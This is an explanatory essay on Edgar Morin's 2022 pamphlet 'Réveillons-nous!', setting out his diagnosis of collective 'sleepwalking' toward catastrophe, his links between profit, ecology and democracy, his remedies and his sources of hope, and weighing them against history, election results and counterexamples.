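# Edgar Morin's "Réveillons-nous!" (2022): its warning, its argument and its reception

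## What is the book, and what does Morin mean by sleepwalking?

*Réveillons-nous!* ("Let us wake up!") is a short political essay by the French sociologist and philosopher Edgar Morin. Denoël published it in Paris in 2022, when Morin was 100. Morin describes humanity as moving toward catastrophe without being aware of it, a condition he calls sleepwalking (*somnambulisme*). He argues that governments and peoples share this condition and that its deepest cause is the way modern societies think.

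Born Edgar Nahoum in Paris on 8 July 1921, to secular Jewish parents from Thessaloniki, Morin joined the Communist Party in 1941 and then the Resistance, where he took the name Morin. Accounts give different dates for his break with the party, mostly because they are dating different events. According to Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales, in *Biography Edgar Morin*, he drew away from 1949 because of the party's Stalinism, and the party expelled him in 1951 over an article in *France Observateur*, which it regarded as a paper of the intelligence services. The Jewish Chronicle also gives 1951. CNRS News' *The long intellectual journey of Edgar Morin* (2021) puts the official break in 1959, but that is eight years after his expulsion and the year of *Autocritique*, his book about how he had deluded himself as a member. By then he had joined the CNRS, the French national research centre, where he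 stayed for the rest of his career. He died on 29 May 2026, aged 104.

His main work, *La Méthode* ("The Method"), appeared in six volumes between 1977 and 2004. It sets out what he called complex thought, a method of studying things in their context and connections while considering their opposed aspects together. He uses "complex" in its Latin sense, which the French national library (BnF) guide *Edgar Morin* renders as "what is woven together". Morin starts from Pascal's remark that nobody can understand the whole without the parts, or the parts without the whole. He sees causes as running in loops. An individual is part of a society, but the society is also present in the individual through its language and culture. Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern applied the same thinking in *Terre-Patrie* (1993), where they introduced the word "polycrisis" for several crises that happen together and make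 one another worse. In the Sahel, for instance, drought, armed conflict and poverty drive people from their homes, and their flight further weakens the states and livelihoods that might have coped with the next drought.

### The book and its moment

*Réveillons-nous!* is a pamphlet in both length and tone. The Spanish edition, *¡Despertemos!* (2024), has 66 pages, and one Goodreads reader finished the French original in barely an hour. A line from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset introduces the book: we do not know what is happening to us, and that is exactly what is happening to us. In its presentation, the Spanish publisher follows this line by asking whether our inertia arises because we fail to see what is in front of us, because we see it inaccurately, because our thinking is in crisis, or because we are all sleepwalking. These are different diagnoses, and much of the book's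 difficulty lies in how they fit together.

*Edgar Morin* (Bellusci, 2022), a review of the Italian edition, describes how Morin begins with the political crisis in France, where he sees a humanist and a reactionary tradition in conflict since the Revolution, and then turns to the crises of the whole planet. In the review's account, the French and planetary crises mirror each other. In a passage the review quotes, Morin lists the ruin of the parties, the decline of democracy, a state bloated by bureaucracy and burdened by lobbies, a society ruled by profit, and a crisis of civilisation. Beneath all of these he places a "more radical and hidden" crisis of thought.

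The book came out around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, on 24 February 2022, and shortly before the first round of France's presidential election on 10 April. Morin had already written about the lessons of the pandemic in *Changeons de voie* (2020), with his wife, the sociologist Sabah Abouessalam. Jordaa and Moyoin (2022) interviewed him about the war and the election for the regional daily *Ouest-France* just after the new book appeared, and a Brazilian site had published a translation of the interview by 8 March.

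Morin almost certainly finished the book before the invasion of Ukraine. This is inferred from its publication date, since a book on sale in the first days of March has normally gone to the printer some weeks earlier. His diagnosis is certainly older than the war. *Edgar Morin. La cultura è il destino comune* (Molinari, 2021), an interview for *La Repubblica* dated 24 December 2021, reported his view that a weakness of collective thinking put European democracies in danger. Morin later wrote a short book about the war, *De guerre en guerre* (2023), in which he said that Ukraine had brought back his memories of the Second World War. *Réveillons-nous!* should therefore not be read as a response to the invasion. It would also be generous to call it a forecast, because a general warning of catastrophes will usually be followed by one before long.

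### Sleepwalking

Sleepwalkers can walk with complete confidence without knowing where they are going. Morin uses this image to describe how a society acts. Ministers legislate, companies invest and voters vote, all for reasons they could explain, but they don't see where their actions together are leading.

Sleepwalking differs from ignorance, which new facts can cure, because a sleepwalker may already have the facts but not put them together. It also differs from denial, in which a person understands an unwelcome claim well enough to push it away, and from powerlessness, in which a person sees the danger and wants to act but cannot. On this strict definition, only a sleepwalker could be saved just by waking up, and the title's call to wake up depends on this distinction.

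Morin had used the word since his first book, *L'An zéro de l'Allemagne* (1946), where he described the defeated Germans, hungry, depressed and prey to rumours, as living in a kind of somnambulism. There it meant the stupor that follows a disaster, whereas in *Réveillons-nous!* it means walking toward one, on the model of the decade before the war. Das Goetheanum's *The Courage to Deal with Complexity* quotes a September 2023 interview with the Swiss newspaper *Le Temps* in which Morin explained the book's phrase "generalised sleepwalking". He said he was thinking above all of what he had lived through in the 1930s and 1940s: Hitler's rise, the Spanish Civil War, Munich and the annexation of Czechoslovakia. He recalled that very few people at the time were aware of the "relentless march towards a global explosion".

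Morin did not exempt himself from the charge of sleepwalking. Duchêne (2026), in *Edgar Morin, France's 'intellectual grandfather', dies aged 104*, recounts that Morin at first favoured peaceful resistance to the Nazis and later counted this as one of his two great errors of judgement. The other was his support for Stalin after the war. He made both errors as an educated young man who followed politics closely.

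The fullest version of the comparison is older than the book. Morin (2014), in *Les somnambules se rendorment* ("The sleepwalkers are falling back to sleep"), wrote in the aftermath of the European elections of May 2014, in which the far-right Front National came first in France. Most of the article is an indictment of the French political class in sentences that begin "they did not see". They did not see the left's own electorate withering away, or the emptiness of their own political ideas, or the fears on which the Front National fed. Then Morin turns to the years before the war. Hitler's arrival in power within a democracy, he writes, shocked people awake for a moment, after which they dozed off again and went on, unaware, to the collapse of 1940. He lists the errors on the way:

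- By not intervening in Spain, the democracies left Germany and Italy free to intervene and give Franco the victory.
- By giving way to Hitler at Munich in 1938, they provoked the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union.
- In 1939 they declared a war and did not fight it.
- In 1940 the errors of the French general staff led to the disaster.

In the first three cases, governments took a step that looked prudent and got the opposite of what they wanted. In *La Méthode*, Morin calls this the "ecology of action". Once someone acts, other people's actions affect the outcome, the person loses control of it, and the result may be the reverse of what they intended. Sleepwalking in this sense means failing to see where one's own actions lead. The politicians of 1938 had noticed Hitler but, on Morin's account, failed to see where their own caution was taking them.

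The history only partly supports Morin. Historians still argue over how much Munich weighed in Stalin's decision to sign with Hitler, and Morin states the link in half a sentence. Nor does the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, fit easily into the idea of sleepwalking. By a well-known account, he despised the crowds that cheered him on his return from Munich because he did not believe the peace would last. If so, he saw the danger and thought he had no better choice. Morin himself told Jordaa and Moyoin that France and Britain declared war in 1939 in order not to wage it, which sounds more like calculation than sleepwalking.

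The 1930s are also a single disaster, and they cannot show how often this kind of unawareness ends in ruin, because nobody writes about the sleepwalkers of crises that ended quietly. Morin does not claim that events repeat themselves. In the same interview he refused to treat Ukraine as a second 1939, because the Western governments at least said openly that they did not want to fight, which he thought realistic. Before the French legislative elections of 2024 he said that tragedies follow one another "with differences", and that the constant is the unawareness of those who govern. His comparison is about that constant, so it holds only if people today really are unaware.

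### Is anyone asleep about the climate?

Climate change is the hardest test for Morin's idea of sleepwalking. If sleepwalking means that nobody has heard the warnings, the description is false here. Morin could say that very few people in the 1930s saw what was coming, but nobody could say that of global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews the science, has issued warnings since 1990, and government delegates approve the summaries of its reports line by line. One of those reports, on the damage already under way, came out on 28 February 2022, at about the same time as Morin's book. Ministers have signed treaties on the subject, and children learn about it at school.

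Morin has two replies, one of which concerns warnings in general. In an interview with Le Monde (2020), he recalled that a public warning of a pandemic before Covid-19 had changed nothing, because people detest messages that disturb their comfort and habits. So a person can hear a warning, and even agree with it, without letting it disturb anything. This describes well how many people live with climate change, but it is close to denial and some way from sleepwalking in the strict sense. The same shift in meaning occurs in the 2014 article, where the leaders "did not see" in some sentences and "closed their eyes" in others, which suggests they had glimpsed something. They also "always wanted to believe" that the Front National would stay below 20 percent.

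The other reply, which the book relies on most, is the crisis of thought, by which Morin means that fragmented, calculating knowledge hides how the world's problems are connected. In a passage that Das Goetheanum quotes from *Réveillons-nous!*, he describes the dominant way of thinking as one that takes objects out of their context, separates elements from one another, and rejects every contradiction as absurd. People can therefore know more and understand less. Morin (2024) made this point in the title of an article, *Le progrès des connaissances a suscité une régression de la pensée* ("The progress of knowledge has brought about a regression of thought").

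Two mechanisms are at work here, and the first is specialisation. Morin told CNRS News in another interview that no significant problem can be perceived from within a single closed discipline. On climate, a climatologist knows the warming, an economist knows growth, an agronomist knows the harvests, and a separate ministry looks after each. All of them may be right within their field. A finance minister can approve a new motorway while an environment minister in the same cabinet announces an emissions target. Both are well informed, but nobody has the job of noticing that the two decisions cancel out. People can therefore sleepwalk even when the facts are public, because nobody bases decisions on how those facts connect.

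The second mechanism is calculation. In 2014 Morin accused the leaders of shutting themselves up in calculations that hide human realities, so that they missed the fear and despair of the people they governed. Calculation also relies on past events, so it can miss new kinds of events. In *Festival de incertidumbres*, an essay from the first weeks of the pandemic, Morin (2020) argued that one could foresee that something unforeseen would happen, but not what, and drew from this the maxim "Expect the unexpected."

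That maxim also gets Morin out of a difficulty he created. If actions escape their authors' control, so that their distant effects are unpredictable, it seems unfair to blame anyone for failing to see where they led. Morin can answer that he blames leaders for planning as if nothing unexpected would happen, not for missing the particular event. This answer works well for the pandemic but less well for the climate, where scientists foresaw the main danger decades ago. They did so by calculation, with models that join the atmosphere, the oceans, the ice and the economy, so the warning he wants people to hear came in large part from the specialists and the computers. He could fairly say that those models succeed because they connect things, but then the fault does not lie in calculation as such.

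The crisis of thought explains how informed people can fail to grasp a danger as a whole, but it does not explain people who grasp it and have reasons to carry on. An oil company whose own scientists understand the greenhouse effect is not sleepwalking. Morin knows that such interests exist. He told the Assemblée nationale during the pandemic that private interests can live as parasites on entire ministries, and when *Le Temps* asked him what stood in the way of a change of course, he named powerful economic interests alongside the "vacuum in thinking". But he does not say how the two are related, and it matters which comes first. If powerful interests maintain the vacuum because they benefit from confusion, better thinking will meet organised resistance, which people will still have to overcome after they wake up.

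Others see the danger and gain nothing from it, but still cannot do much alone. Suppose there are 100 similar countries, and each country's emissions cuts cost it 1 and yield benefits worth 10, spread evenly over all 100. A country that cuts alone pays 1 and gets back 0.1, but if every country cuts, each gets back 10. Each would therefore like the others to act and has reason to wait. Waking governments to the danger would not change this, because it holds even when they all understand the situation perfectly.

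Morin would probably object to this calculation. He sees counting costs and benefits country by country as fragmented thinking, since the countries share one planet and one fate. *Réveillons-nous!* asks people to link their homelands, from the family to Europe, within a common "earthly homeland". A government that truly thought this way would count the other 9.9 as its own and would cut at once. But it would have changed what it cares about as well as what it knows, and it would still need some assurance that the other 99 had changed too.

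## How does Morin link technology, profit, ecology and democracy?

Morin argues that globalisation has given countries a shared fate without making them able to count on one another. Trade, air travel and data networks connect them, but none of these ties obliges anyone to help. In *Réveillons-nous!*, he criticises techno-economic domination, in which science, technology and the economy, joined together and driven by profit, rule over societies that do not control them. He had already argued in *Más allá de la globalización y del desarrollo, desesperanzas y esperanzas* (2019) that humanity must go beyond globalisation and techno-economic development to avoid catastrophe.

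### From globalisation to the neo-authoritarian state

Put in order, the argument has four steps, and Morin states some of them more fully than others.

1. Globalisation joins the world by technology and markets without creating solidarity. Morin says this plainly in interviews. He told Molinari, shortly before the book came out, that globalisation had created interconnections with no real solidarity in them.
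2. Science, technology and the economy together release a power that profit steers and nobody controls. Most of this comes from the book. In a review of the Italian edition, Castellana (2022) quotes Morin on the "scientific-technical-economic trinity" and on a globalisation that is "nothing other than the globalisation of the omnipotence of profit". The claim that nobody is in control comes from Morin's remarks elsewhere.
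3. This power damages the living world and subjects peoples. Morin states the result in the book, where Castellana finds "ecological catastrophes" and the servitude of peoples, but the reader has to supply the mechanism.
4. Fear, resentment, lobbies and financial interests then weaken democracy and favour neo-authoritarian states, which keep a semi-democratic front. Castellana quotes the outcome from the book. Bellusci reports the fear and resentment, but from Morin's pages on France, and the reader must extend them to the world.

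Economists have a standard explanation of how profit causes ecological damage. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money, while the village downstream bears the harm and a cleaner competitor loses business. Polluting is therefore profitable wherever no law puts a price on the damage. This fits Morin's wording in 2024, when he blamed "uncontrolled" profit and called it a major cause of the ecological crisis, which allows for other causes. Those are needed to explain cases like the Soviet Union, which had no shareholders but drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton. Morin told Molinari that profit or the will to power of states drove the development harming the biosphere, and this version is easier to defend than the one in which profit is omnipotent.

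Morin's claim about the subjection of peoples is vaguer. He told French deputies in 2020 that globalisation had destroyed communities and created small islands of prosperity among slums. But he also told them that westernisation had freed young people from marriages and trades that others chose for them, which fits poorly with the claim of subjection.

The argument also does not explain how damage to nature would damage democracy. In the passage Castellana quotes, the crisis of democracy comes from "these same destructive forces", meaning the trinity itself, so the same power harms both directly. Morin offered one explanation at the 2020 hearing, where he said that warming would set off migrations, that migrations would cause conflicts, and that countries might go to war over water. The French yellow vest protests of 2018 suggest another, which he does not use. They began against a fuel tax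 meant partly to cut emissions, so the resentment came from a remedy for the ecological crisis before the crisis itself had done most voters much harm.

At the same hearing, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, en visioconférence, de M. Edgar Morin, philosophe et sociologue* (2020), the deputy Hervé Berville raised a good objection to Morin's long-held view that globalisation has three engines, science, technology and the economy, but no pilot. Berville asked where politics came in, given that Donald Trump and other populists were visibly changing trade agreements and the fate of the Paris climate accord. Morin agreed that politics played a part, but said it was the politics of economic liberalism, through which the economy dominates politics. That answer fits the privatisations of the 1980s and 1990s better than it fits Trump, who was raising tariffs.

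It also changes the claim, because if governments handed control to the markets, they made a choice and can make a different one. Morin seems to have thought so too, since he had told the deputies earlier that neither Europe nor globalisation had left France unable to act. "Nobody controls it" makes most sense as "nobody is controlling it at the moment".

### One virus, followed through

Morin's fullest example is Covid-19, which he discussed with Truong in *Cette crise nous pousse à nous interroger sur notre mode de vie*. *Le Monde* published the interview in April 2020, during France's first lockdown and almost two years before the book.

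Morin begins his account before the virus, when France had replaced stocks with just-in-time supply, in which goods arrive only as buyers need them. The pursuit of profitability had also squeezed the hospitals and led the country to give up making its own masks. When the virus arrived, France was short of masks, tests and breathing equipment. The lockdown then choked the economy and turned inward lives that had been spent largely outside the home. It also exposed inequalities between families crowded into small flats and people who had left for a second home in the country.

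The shock spread to politics because no international or European body could organise a joint response, and states looked after themselves. Morin's examples are the masks bound for Italy that the Czech Republic "stole" and the Chinese masks bound for France that the United States diverted. The Czech government said it had raided traffickers, and it later sent Italy replacements, but the dispute still suggests that European solidarity was weak.

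Morin uses feedback to explain how a crisis spreads. In ordinary times, negative feedback limits departures from a society's routines. In a crisis these controls fail, and positive feedback can make a departure grow, because its effects reinforce it. For example, if one country bans mask exports, its neighbours run short and ban exports too, which makes the first country feel its caution was justified. Helpful departures can spread in the same way. Morin pointed to firms that switched to making masks, and to neighbours who delivered food and looked after one another's children.

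The example supports his claim about connection without solidarity, and it shows how a saving that looks sensible in a good year can be ruinous in a bad one. It is much less informative about ecology. Morin told Truong that nobody was sure whether the virus came from a market or a laboratory, and he told the deputies that the pandemic was only indirectly linked to ecological damage. The example also does not show a health shock turning a democracy into a neo-authoritarian state. Morin regarded the lockdown as temporary and accepted it. He was worried about a longer democratic decline that had started well before 2020 in countries including Russia, Turkey and Hungary.

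The combination of science, technology and business that Morin blames also produced vaccines in under a year, with much of the work done by companies that expected to make money. By December 2021 he was criticizing how the vaccines were distributed, telling Molinari that nations had been selfish. The criticism is well supported, because rich countries had bought far more than their share.

### The two Frances and the election of 2022

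In the book, Morin applies the argument to his own country through the conflict between humanist and reactionary France. He told Jordaa and Moyoin (2022) that humanist France was born in 1789 with the Declaration of the Rights of Man and of the Citizen. In his account, reactionary France looks back to when the country was a great power and blames humanist ideas for its decline into a middling one. The two have alternated or coexisted ever since.

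Morin said that reactionary France in the 1930s identified with Charles Maurras (1868–1952), the leading thinker of the royalist movement Action française. Maurras preached an extreme, antisemitic and xenophobic nationalism and later backed the Vichy regime. "Zemmour is the Maurras of today," Morin said. Éric Zemmour, a journalist and television polemicist, was then running for president on a promise to stop immigration. Morin accused him of the worst kind of nationalism, which leads to the ethnic and religious cleansing of immigrants and Islam. Bellusci's review confirms that the book names Zemmour and Marine Le Pen's nationalist right, but the comparison with Maurras comes from the interview.

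The comparison between Zemmour and Maurras is about doctrine, and it works best at that level. Both men define the nation by descent and religion and treat a minority as foreign to it, although the minority has changed and Zemmour is from a Jewish family. But Maurras despised the Republic and wanted a king, whereas Zemmour wanted to be its president. In *Eric Zemmour, The New Face of the French Far Right*, Schir and Laruelle (2022) make a more recent comparison, to a French version of Trump's "Make America Great Again". They also call Zemmour neoliberal and "media-sponsored". This supports Morin's argument more than the comparison with Maurras does, because it describes a candidate who did combine money and resentment.

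In the account Morin gave Molinari, resentment enters politics through the anxiety that a grave crisis produces. People respond to this anxiety in two ways. Some look for a magical return to an earlier state, or for a scapegoat to blame for everything. Others invent new forms of mutual aid, but these remain scattered and without direction. He noted that the crash of 1929 led to Roosevelt as well as to Hitler. The example is fair, but it weakens his argument, because if the same slump can lead to the New Deal or to Nazism, some other factor must determine which one follows.

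In Bellusci's reading, Morin thought reactionary France seemed to be gaining the upper hand. The official results of the April 2022 election partly supported this view. In the first round, on 10 April, Emmanuel Macron took 27.9 percent, Le Pen 23.2 and the left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon 22.0. Zemmour came fourth with 7.1. Two weeks later, Macron beat Le Pen by 58.5 percent to 41.5.

So Zemmour, whom Morin had singled out, did badly, and the reactionary side lost, though by a smaller margin than in earlier run-offs. Le Pen had won 33.9 percent in the 2017 run-off, and her father 17.8 percent in 2002. Schir and Laruelle also warn against reading too much into Zemmour's modest score, since he had created a political brand that would last.

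The election result does not fit neatly into Morin's division of France into humanist and reactionary halves. Macron's voters kept reactionary France out of power, but Morin did not regard him as the candidate of humanist France. He told Jordaa and Moyoin that he saw nobody who could embody its awakening, and that Macron would have to change course. Morin's division also leaves out a good part of the electorate, which wanted neither ethnic nationalism nor a curb on the power of money.

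### Technology, surveillance and artificial intelligence

In a passage of the book quoted by Castellana, Morin wants politics to "regulate and control technical development", but he does not ask anyone to give technology up. This is more a direction than a policy, since the phrase doesn't specify which technologies should be controlled or who should control them.

Morin worries that people are coming to live like machines in their everyday lives. When Jordaa and Moyoin asked him about the book's hope for a more convivial life, he described the mechanisation of life, and even the "industrialisation of our personal lives", giving bureaucratic constraints and industrial food as examples. He had told the deputies in 2020 that clock time increasingly governs people's lives and that it differs from the time they experience inwardly.

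Morin links technology to democracy through surveillance. In March 2022 he spoke of a future totalitarian system based on computerised control of every individual, though he thought that even this would have flaws. In a later interview, Politique Internationale's *Polycrises and the quest for a ‘new way’*, he warned of a "neo-totalitarianism" that watches people through smartphones, e-mail and facial recognition as well as through the police. This list comes from the interview, not from *Réveillons-nous!*.

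It also complicates the call to regulate. The state is the obvious body to control technology, but in this warning the state holds the data. A government strong enough to discipline a technology company can also demand the company's records. Morin would presumably answer that citizens must control the state, which means that regulation can be safe only if democracy already works.

Neither Castellana nor Bellusci mentions artificial intelligence or transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. The Spanish publisher's presentation of Morin's essay does not mention them either. The book may still refer to them in passing, since reviewers leave things out, but they do not seem to play a large part in its argument.

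Morin spoke about transhumanism in the two years before the book. He told Truong that it was a "euphoric madness" which predicts that humans will become immortal and control everything through artificial intelligence. He disputed the claim of control. Medicine may delay death from old age, he said, but accidents will still crush bodies, and bacteria and viruses will keep changing to resist whatever people use against them. Humans act on the world but it also acts on them, so more power does not give them mastery over it. This argument would hold even if artificial intelligence were powerful. He was milder with Molinari, wondering whether the fabulous promises of science might serve to improve relations between people instead of increasing human powers.

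### Do the links hold?

Both trends that alarm Morin are real. The V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, estimated in its *Democracy Report 2025* that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. A good part of that figure comes from India, which V-Dem counts as an autocracy. The same year was the hottest on record, about 1.55°C above the 1850–1900 average by the World Meteorological Organization's estimate.

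Two trends that move together may share a cause, one may drive the other, or they may coincide by chance. The correlation also looks weaker over a longer period. From the mid-1970s to the end of the century, democracy spread through southern Europe, Latin America and much of eastern Europe while the planet warmed and markets opened. If techno-economic domination undermines democracy, the effect took a long time to start, and Morin would have to explain what changed.

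Better evidence would compare countries, or the same country before and after a shock. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch did this in *Going to Extremes* (2016), using more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to 13. This supports Morin's view that economic distress feeds reaction. But ordinary recessions had no such effect, and most of the political damage had faded after ten years. The finding also concerns only banking crises, so it cannot support what Morin says about science, technology and ecology.

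Denmark is a useful counterexample. It exports more than half of what it produces, which leaves it highly exposed to world markets, yet V-Dem ranks it at or near the top of the world's liberal democracies. Morin could reasonably reply that Danish taxes, unions and public services keep profit under control, as he recommends. That reply would defend his remedy, but it would also mean that a small country inside the global economy can exercise the control he says is missing.

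Another objection is to the word "polycrisis", which Morin uses for crises that make one another worse. The American political scientist Daniel Drezner treated it as a buzzword in a January 2023 article for Vox. The complaint is that the word may distract people from root causes, and that a picture of overwhelming complexity can discourage them from acting at all.

A reply to Drezner is that Morin is describing feedback between causes, which a list of separate root causes would miss. Suppose two crises would each have a severity of 1 alone, but each adds half of its own severity to the other. Both then settle at 2, for a total of 4. Removing the original cause of one crisis lowers the total from 4 to 2, whereas without feedback it would lower the total from 2 to 1. Feedback therefore gives people more reason to address a root cause, because easing one crisis also eases the other. Morin does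 name such causes, including uncontrolled profit, so Drezner's complaint applies better to people who use the word without naming any.

The calculation works only because the "half" is known, and Morin never estimates how strongly one crisis affects another. He also pays little attention to crises that make each other milder. In 2020, the lockdowns that hurt the economy also cut the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels by about 5 percent. Two years later, China's lockdowns reduced its demand for imported gas, leaving more for European countries that were trying to do without Russian gas.

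## What does Morin ask people to do?

In *Réveillons-nous!*, Morin asks people to start by reforming how they think, and he expects better politics to follow. According to *La Vía para el futuro de la humanidad* (2012), a review of his earlier book *La Voie* ("The Way", 2011), he already held that thought, knowledge and education change first, and that new policies then become possible.

### The reform of thought

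With this reform Morin wants to correct two habits behind the crisis of thought, the neglect of context and the refusal of contradiction.

In CNRS Le journal's *Edgar Morin ou l'éloge de la pensée complexe*, Morin illustrates what context adds with a thesis he had come across on how ministers' aides marked urgent files. They began with a stamp reading U for "urgent", then needed TU for "very urgent", and then TTU. Morin saw in the stamps the growing time pressure of modern life, while someone who looked only at the office might recommend a better filing system.

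When people face contradictions, Morin wants them to "simultaneously recognise, differentiate and unite complementary antagonisms", in Das Goetheanum's translation of the book. These are pairs that oppose but also need each other. He gave French deputies an example from biology in 2020. Darwin emphasised competition between living things, while the Russian anarchist and naturalist Peter Kropotkin emphasised cooperation, and Morin thought that people need both to understand nature.

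Morin asks the many people who treat love of country and concern for humanity as rivals to think of family, region, nation and Europe as concentric circles within the larger circle of the Earth. He admits that the two loyalties can clash, but like the French socialist Jean Jaurès, he separates patriotism from closed nationalism and argues that only the latter excludes other peoples. He adds that humanity exists only through its many cultures, so a Breton who cares about the Earth has no reason to give up an attachment to Brittany.

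This departs less from ordinary logic than Morin suggests when he blames a rationality "limited to Aristotelian logic". Aristotle's rule is that a thing cannot both have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect, so a person can be both Breton and European without breaking it. Most of Morin's pairs stop being contradictions once he has said what each half applies to, and Aristotle would have handled them the same way.

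The circles also give no order of priority. Suppose a government has a million doses of vaccine and can give them either to healthy young adults at home or to elderly people abroad. Both loyalties are legitimate, but each dose can go to only one person. A minister who thought as Morin suggests would notice the people abroad, which is a real gain, but would still not know how many doses to send.

### Humanist politics

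Morin builds a politics on this reform. Two of its aims, which Castellana quotes from the second part of the book, are to "civilise the Earth" and to "transform the human species into humanity". The biological species would become humanity, in Morin's sense, if its members recognised that they share one fate and acted accordingly. He considers this necessary for survival as well as for progress.

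These aims are much older than the book. They appear in almost the same words in Morin's *La pensée socialiste en ruine* (2022), a reprint of an essay that *Le Monde* first published in April 1993. So do the circles of loyalty and the demand to regulate and control technical development. Morin therefore didn't design this programme for the crises of 2022, and by then politicians had had 29 years to take it up, though he could reasonably say that the problems had not gone away.

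The essay also helps to explain why, as Bellusci reports, Morin appeals to everyone but first to the parties of the European left. He wants them to recover socialism's original hopes of individual freedom, fraternity and a better society. In 1993 he argued that the ideas supporting those hopes had collapsed. Marx had believed that science gave certainty, that history moved toward progress and that the working class would create a classless society. When left-wing leaders stopped believing this, they put nothing in its place and relied on experts and opinion polls from day to day. Morin therefore thinks that a more modern or more moderate left would not be enough, and that the left needs new ideas about the world before it can have a new programme.

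Bellusci lists technology among the things Morin wants to humanise, along with the welfare state, bureaucracy, suburbs and borders. The list contains no details of how he would do this. Morin gave one hint in the 1993 essay, where he wrote that computing was putting people out of work but could free them if a social change accompanied the technical one. He did not specify that social change, though shorter working hours would be an obvious candidate.

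Castellana's review, in its Portuguese translation, also describes a humanist politics of "public health" and of the health of the Earth. This could mean that a state that protects people from disease should also protect the air, water and soil they live on, but the medical sense may come from translation. In the Libération interview *L'heure d'une nouvelle résistance est venue* (2024), Morin said that the left had to find a new way of *salut public*, which means the safety or rescue of the public, as in the Committee of Public Safety of 1793. Italians call that committee the *Comitato di salute pubblica*, and *salute* is also their ordinary word for health. If Morin used the same French phrase in the book, he was asking for a rescue, which fits the book's title better.

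### The measures of 2020

Morin's concrete proposals are in *Changeons de voie*, his earlier book on the pandemic (2020), rather than in *Réveillons-nous!*. Alvarado Cuervo's review, *Cambiemos de vía. Lecciones de la Pandemia* (2021), lists the five parts of the new course he proposes: policies for the nation, for civilisation, for humanity and for the Earth, and a "regenerated humanism". Mercado-Percia's review, *Cambiemos de vía. Lecciones de la pandemia* (2022), explains why Morin speaks of changing course rather than of revolution. The Soviet and Maoist revolutions produced new oppression, and their failure brought back the capitalism and religion they had tried to abolish. Morin prefers a "metamorphosis", which changes a society just as deeply but keeps its cultures and knowledge.

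Morin presented the book to the foreign affairs committee of the Assemblée nationale in June 2020. His proposals there included the following:

- France should be able to make its own medicines, perhaps together with its neighbours, and grow a minimum of its own food on mixed farms.
- The state should ban products that manufacturers design to wear out early.
- Public investment should go into clean energy and into cleaning up cities and countryside, with less car traffic and less industrial farming.
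- Towns should have "houses of solidarity", and young people should do a civic service that helps those in distress.
- Ministries should free themselves from lobbies and loosen their hierarchies, without adding or cutting posts.
- Schools should teach ecology as a science.

Some of these proposals were less of a change than they sound, because France had already made planned obsolescence a criminal offence in 2015 and had run a voluntary civic service for young people since 2010.

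Morin's more original proposals combine opposed policies. He told Truong that countries should globalise whatever involves cooperation but "deglobalise" enough to secure their food and health. He also wanted growth in essential and durable goods and "degrowth" in frivolous and throwaway ones. This differs from the usual argument about growth, in which both sides treat the economy as a single quantity that should go up or down. Suppose half of an economy worth 100 consists of food, health and clean energy, and the other half of throwaway goods. If the first half grows by 10 percent and the second shrinks by 20 percent, the total falls from 100 to 95. A government that looks only at the total would see a recession, even though people have more of what they need.

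It would still have to pay pensions and debts out of that smaller total, and somebody would have to decide what is frivolous. Morin gave the easy example of sugary drinks. He also admitted to Truong that when the lockdown reduced life to what was indispensable, it made people thirst for what was superfluous. Mercado-Percia objects that most people have no intention of giving up consumerism, and that governments were encouraging it to revive their economies. Morin hoped the lockdown would moderate consumerism, but he said a real change would need other incentives, which he did not specify.

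### Understanding before indignation

The obvious predecessor of *Réveillons-nous!* is *Indignez-vous!* ("Time for Outrage!", 2010), a pamphlet by Stéphane Hessel, a former Resistance member and diplomat who was then 93. It sold millions of copies and gave Spain's *indignados* protesters their name. When Jordaa and Moyoin asked Morin whether people should become indignant, as Hessel urged, or commit themselves to a cause, he replied that they also have to think, and that they must first understand what kind of world they live in. He was not dismissing Hessel, with whom he had written a book in 2011.

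People can be indignant about a wrong without knowing what caused it, and they can easily blame the wrong people. Morin's argument about scapegoats gives him good reason to worry about this. As his example of a thinker who tried to understand first, he chose Marx, who "even if he was wrong" had wanted to work out what human beings and their history were. The example is not very reassuring, because Marx's years of study did not keep him from a faith in the mission of the working class that Morin, in 1993, had called perhaps the most tragic and devastating illusion of all.

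Morin did not follow this order himself either. He told Libération that he only acquired "resistance of the mind" at 28, in 1949 or 1950, after he had joined both the Resistance and the Communist Party. He was right to join the Resistance and later regretted joining the party. If he had waited for the understanding he now recommends, he would not have joined the party, but the war would have ended before he could join the Resistance.

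### Three principles of hope

Morin offers three principles of hope for times when the odds look desperate. In the version he gave Jordaa and Moyoin, the first is to bet on the improbable, as in December 1941, when the Soviet Union seemed lost but General Zhukov saved Moscow and, within days, the United States entered the war. The second is to trust in a minority's creativity and its resistance to oppression, as with Nelson Mandela. The third is that even the worst totalitarian system, one that controlled every individual by computer, would have flaws.

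In Castellana's version of the second principle, hope rests on the "additional" capacities of the human brain, which people have not yet fully explored because "we are still in the prehistory of the mind". This version is almost certainly in the book, because Castellana is reviewing the book and quotes these words, whereas the Ouest-France version comes from a conversation. The 1993 essay, which shares much with the book, also mentions the brain's unused powers and the prehistory of the mind. Castellana's version is compatible with the Ouest-France one, since a minority that invents a new form of resistance is using capacities that others have left idle.

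The claim makes more sense as one about what people can learn than as one about biology, since brain scans do not show a large reserve of unused tissue. Humans had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone could write, and today most adults can read. But unused capacities make improvement possible without making it any more likely than harm. Morin himself wrote in 1993 that the species which had the brain of Mozart also had the brains of Stalin and Hitler.

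The third principle also differs between the two versions. In Castellana's, Morin says that a system which turns people into machines cannot last long, but in the interview he says only that it will always have flaws. The weaker claim is safer, since the Soviet Union lasted about seventy years and North Korea's regime has lasted longer. This principle and the Mandela example both concern tyranny. They offer little help with the climate, because the melting of an ice sheet does not depend on people who might rebel.

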